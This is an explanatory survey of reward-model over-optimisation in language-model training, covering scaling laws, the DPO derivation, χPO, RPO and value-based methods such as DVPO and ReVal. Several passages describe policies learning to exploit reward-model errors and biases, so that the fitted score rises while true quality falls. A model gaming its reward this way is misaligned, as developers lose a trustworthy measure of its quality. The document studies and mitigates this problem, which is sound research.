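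A language model trained against a fitted reward can learn to write responses that the reward model scores too highly, so the fitted reward keeps rising while their quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is the language-model form of relying on a reward estimate where there is little data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. They then optimised responses against the small models and checked the gold score. One method was best-of-n sampling, which writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

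gain = d · (a − b · d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Training with PPO gave a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the last d. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

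√(min(log M, K))

The logarithm comes from a simple model in which each response has an independent Gaussian reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those 2M, and the largest of m Gaussian draws grows only as √(2 log m). In this model, if every response suits every prompt, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the upper limit on the gain from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations and roughly doubles the useful KL divergence.

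The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each reward model, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold score across best-of-n settings up to n = 8,192. With the smallest reward model and error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so this test barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms. For the larger reward models, √(log M) fit better than log M when labels were error-free. Under either form, the gain from extra comparisons shrinks quickly.

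These peaks are optimistic because finding the best n required the gold score, which a developer does not have. The study selected and reweighted sampled responses but did not train a policy.

Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for three methods that train directly on preferences, at model sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), performance can begin to decline before training completes one pass through the data.

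### What clipping and the KL penalty protect against

Standard training with PPO combines clipping, a trust region, with a KL penalty to the starting model, a behaviour constraint. Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without the KL penalty, and the models moved steadily away from the starting point despite the clipping. With the penalty, the models stopped earlier but reached the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and could not explain why PPO's own limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

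Neither limit depends on how many labels support a score. The KL penalty also measures distance from the starting model, but other models may have generated the responses in the dataset. A response can then be likely under the starting model but absent from the comparisons, and the penalty does little to discourage it, even if its fitted reward is unreliable.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

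Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the KL-constrained solution for a response y, with the starting model π₀ as the reference policy:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

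r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

Every policy therefore implies a reward, up to a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

DPO adjusts the policy π to make the recorded labels likely. Contrastive preference learning has the same form, but it replaces the starting model with a uniform distribution and uses a discounted sum over steps.

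Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no new responses during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts this as an advantage when another model wrote the data, but adds that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

With a small β, fitting even a moderate preference requires a large change in the policy. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and with β = 0.1 the odds of A against B must rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. With only one label for the pair, the fitted gap grows without limit, so training pushes B's probability towards zero.

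### How probability moves to responses outside the data

Like contrastive preference learning, DPO can favour unseen responses as much as recorded ones. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequence with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting model gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the only preference label ranks a above b.

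The loss is lowest when b has a probability of zero, whatever the probability of a. A model that always writes a is optimal, but so is one that writes a half the time and c the other half. The second model averages a reward of 0.5, below the starting model's 0.675. The KL penalty in the derivation does not prevent this, because β only changes how strongly each recorded pair affects training.

The tie in this example could still break in favour of a. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) gives a case in which DPO raises the probability of an unseen bad response. The table shows the calculation for 100 labelled pairs and β = 0.1.

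| Response | Starting model | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Excellent, rare | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | below 0.1% |
| Bad, rare | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Bad, common | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |

The learner considers just two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

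DPO then lowers the probability of both responses that people compared, including the one they usually preferred. The model extrapolates a high reward to a response outside the data, and raising that response's probability lowers theirs. The average true reward falls from 0.255 to 0.20. This example offers one explanation for why developers have often seen preferred responses become less likely during DPO training.

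### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a stronger one. Their method, χPO, subtracts β times the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the responses the new policy writes. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this average is the chi-squared divergence. A smaller role remains for the KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so that the DPO derivation still works. In the loss, the only major change is to replace each log(π/π₀) with

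π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)

The first term grows much faster than the logarithm when a response becomes far more likely than before. For rewards between 0 and R, the KL penalty allows a response's probability to grow by a factor of up to exp(R/β), while χPO limits that factor to the order of 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit drops from about 22,000 to about 11.

In the example with four responses, the same wrong reward now leads to a policy that writes the decent response 93% of the time and the rare bad one 3% of the time. Raising DPO's β to 0.2 would also help, giving 83% and 10% respectively. But Huang and colleagues describe a more elaborate example in which no value of β makes DPO's loss shrink at a comparable rate.

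The chi-squared penalty works well because it matches the way reward errors grow. If e is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps on recorded pairs, and C is a policy's average ratio π/π₀, then the error in that policy's estimated reward is at most about e · √C. A policy that always writes a response with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore has a possible error ten times as large as one that always writes a response with a starting probability of 1 in 100. Its KL penalty is only twice as large, but its chi-squared penalty is 100 times as large.

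This is also why χPO needs coverage of only one good policy. Two errors contribute to its loss relative to a target policy: the error for the target and the error for the policy that training selects. The second could be huge, because the selected policy may be badly covered. But the objective also subtracts β · C for that policy, and

e · √C − β · C ≤ e² / (4β)

for every C. However far the selected policy moves from the data, its coverage drops out of the bound. The remaining terms depend on the target's coverage and on β. With a well-chosen β, the loss is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C now belongs to the target and n is the number of labels. A KL penalty grows too slowly to cancel the error in this way, so DPO's guarantee requires coverage of every policy it might select.

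The theorem assumes that the starting model generated the recorded pairs, an assumption that many preference datasets violate. The best β depends on the target's coverage, which is unknown. A default β still works, but the loss then grows in proportion to C instead of √C. The result also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can form cycles, no algorithm can succeed with coverage of a single policy.

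One experiment used χPO to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
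| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard settings in the first row, the two methods perform about equally well. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates a weak penalty and long training, which matters when these settings can't be chosen reliably. The experiment covers one small model and one task. A later paper, *SquareχPO* (2025), extends the method to private and corrupted labels.

### A supervised loss that acts as an adversary

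Liu and colleagues start from a game like the one in APPO but derive a different fix. In their game, the adversary incurs a penalty for disagreeing with the labels themselves, and the policy's score is its reward relative to a baseline, minus a KL penalty.

The game becomes simple if the adversary moves first. For any reward r, the best reply is the KL-constrained solution π, and its score before subtracting the baseline is β · log Z. The DPO identity gives the baseline's average reward as β · log Z plus the average of β · log(π/π₀) over baseline responses. Subtracting one from the other cancels Z and leaves

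−β · average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over baseline responses

Since π₀ is fixed, minimising this expression makes baseline responses likely, which is what supervised fine-tuning does. The objective is therefore the DPO loss plus a weighted imitation loss. Liu and colleagues call it regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

RPO resolves the tie between a and c if the preferred responses are the baseline. The imitation loss is 0 for always writing a and 0.69 for splitting evenly between a and c. Liu and colleagues report that, on two families of seven-billion-parameter models, RPO reduced the fall in the probability of preferred responses and scored higher than DPO on standard chat benchmarks. The choice of baseline matters with suboptimal data because a preferred response may only be the better of two poor ones.

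Liu and colleagues prove that, in the original game, the data need to cover only the target policy well. This guarantee carries over to the practical loss only if the order of moves makes no difference. Huang and colleagues object that the existing proofs need a convexity condition that language models do not meet, and they show that the method can fail without it. In their example with four responses, the policies for the two candidate rewards give the same probability to each recorded response, so an imitation loss on those responses is the same for both policies.

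### Learning values for tokens

Both repairs train the policy directly. Value functions are less common in language-model training, although they could assign credit to particular parts of a response. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that language models already output a policy, so value-based methods need extra design work. However, those methods can make better use of old data.

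*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) introduced an early method that applied IQL to tokens and added a conservative term from CQL. The method used the learned values to adjust the token probabilities of a model of the recorded behaviour, rather than training a separate policy. Its rewards came from user-specified functions, so it did not learn from preferences. *Q-SFT* describes value-based methods of this kind as particularly hard to scale to large language models.

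Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, train a value model on the data that would normally train a reward model. The paper, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, calls the method decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO). It has two stages:

1. Train a model to predict the final score of a response from each partial response. The score arrives at the last token, and backups through the recorded tokens carry it to earlier ones. The model also receives a sample of the policy's other answers, which indicates whose behaviour it is evaluating.
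2. Freeze the value model. Let the language model write fresh responses, and update it with PPO's clipped objective, using the frozen values as advantages.

DVPO mainly used numerical scores from UltraFeedback or an existing reward model. In a separate test with preference pairs, Huang, Wang and colleagues scored preferred responses +1 and rejected ones −1, as in binary reward labelling, and found comparable results.

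On UltraFeedback test data, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the frozen model was 68.1% accurate, while a value network that PPO trained alongside the policy was 60.6% accurate. The table shows results on two chat benchmarks for training that started from models already able to follow instructions. GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares several newly generated responses to the same prompt and needs no value network.

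| Method | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.6 | 17.1 | 20.6 | 34.4 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 26.8 | 32.6 | 40.3 |
| PPO | 19.4 | 19.6 | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 27.2 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| DVPO | 24.7 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 42.6 |

DVPO's lead was much smaller in an experiment that began with a Llama base model of the same size, where it beat PPO by 0.2 points or less on each of three benchmarks. The clearer gain is in efficiency. Huang, Wang and colleagues report that DVPO used 30–40% less memory and 30–45% less training time.

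DVPO's value model contains no more information about people's wishes than a reward model trained on the same labels, and it is not pessimistic. Like BPPO, DVPO keeps using values from the original data as the policy moves away from that data. The DVPO paper acknowledges that the method assumes adequate coverage and that fixed values may mislead a policy that changes a lot.

ReVal makes more use of Bellman backups, but with a different kind of reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train on mathematics problems where a program can check the final answer. They treat the model's logits, the numbers it converts into token probabilities, as Q-values. The loss for a response y with reward r is

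( log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + V − V₀ − r/β )²

where V is the value of the prompt, calculated from the logits for the first token, and V₀ is the starting model's version. This is the identity behind DPO with V − V₀ in place of log Z. DPO cancels that term by comparing two responses, while ReVal estimates it and can therefore learn from a single scored response.

The loss does not require responses from the current policy, so ReVal stores recent responses and trains on each about twice. It averaged 45.6 over seven benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.4 for GRPO. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it averaged 39.6 and GRPO averaged 38.4. When each prompt received only one response per round, ReVal reached its best results with 470 rounds of generation, while GRPO needed 580.

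These results do not show that ReVal would work on fixed preference data, because it keeps adding fresh, correctly scored responses to its store. With the seven-billion-parameter model, progress stopped after about 200 steps unless Wang and colleagues periodically replaced the reference π₀ with the current policy. These replacements allow the policy to drift further from the original reference. A checkable reward can correct that drift, but the replacements would be risky with fixed preference data, because a fixed reward model with errors may reinforce the drift.

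### Fixed responses or fresh ones

In theory, fresh data is better than fixed data when it comes with new preference labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that any offline method whose pairs all come from the starting model needs a number of pairs that grows at least in proportion to a coverage coefficient, which can be very large. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects comparisons of the current policy's responses has an exponentially smaller overhead, because good responses become common in its data as the policy improves.

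Fresh responses without new labels have a more limited benefit. They let a reward model score responses that DPO does not train on. In the example with a, b and c, if the model starts writing c, training will discourage it as long as the reward model rates c poorly. If the reward model overrates c, training on fresh responses will reinforce it.

Experimental results are mixed, as this argument would suggest. In the DVPO comparison, PPO scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard but lower on AlpacaEval 2 with both models. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with a nine-billion-parameter model. Offline DPO improved on the starting model by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of it. *CroCo* attributes the online result to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. Offline DPO uses the reward model only once, to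 label the dataset.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) examines why repeated rounds of DPO usually outperform a single offline round. In controlled experiments, Zhang found that a key factor was the separate preference model used to label new pairs in repeated DPO. Zhang then trained such a model on the fixed data and used its predicted probabilities to train the policy offline. The resulting policy performed comparably to one trained with repeated DPO and took about 42% less time to train. Part of the apparent advantage of newly generated responses may therefore come from having an explicit model of preferences.

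The source of the fixed data also matters. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent, which searches for information over many steps, with offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs. The agent generated the trajectories, and each pair contrasts one of its two best attempts at a task with one of its two worst. At least at the start of training, this avoids the mismatch between the data and the agent's own behavior that occurs when other models generate the pairs.

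More recent work suggests that a fixed dataset can be more useful if it records a policy as it improves. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) saves every response from an online run, then trains a new copy of the starting model to imitate them in their original order, including the wrong answers. As its title states, this can recover the results of the online run. The archive covers each stage of learning from the starting model to the final one, but creating it requires running the online training first.

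A small amount of new data can still improve results. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) combines a learned value function with a limited number of new responses and reports better results than fine-tuning the policy directly on offline data with DPO or GRPO.
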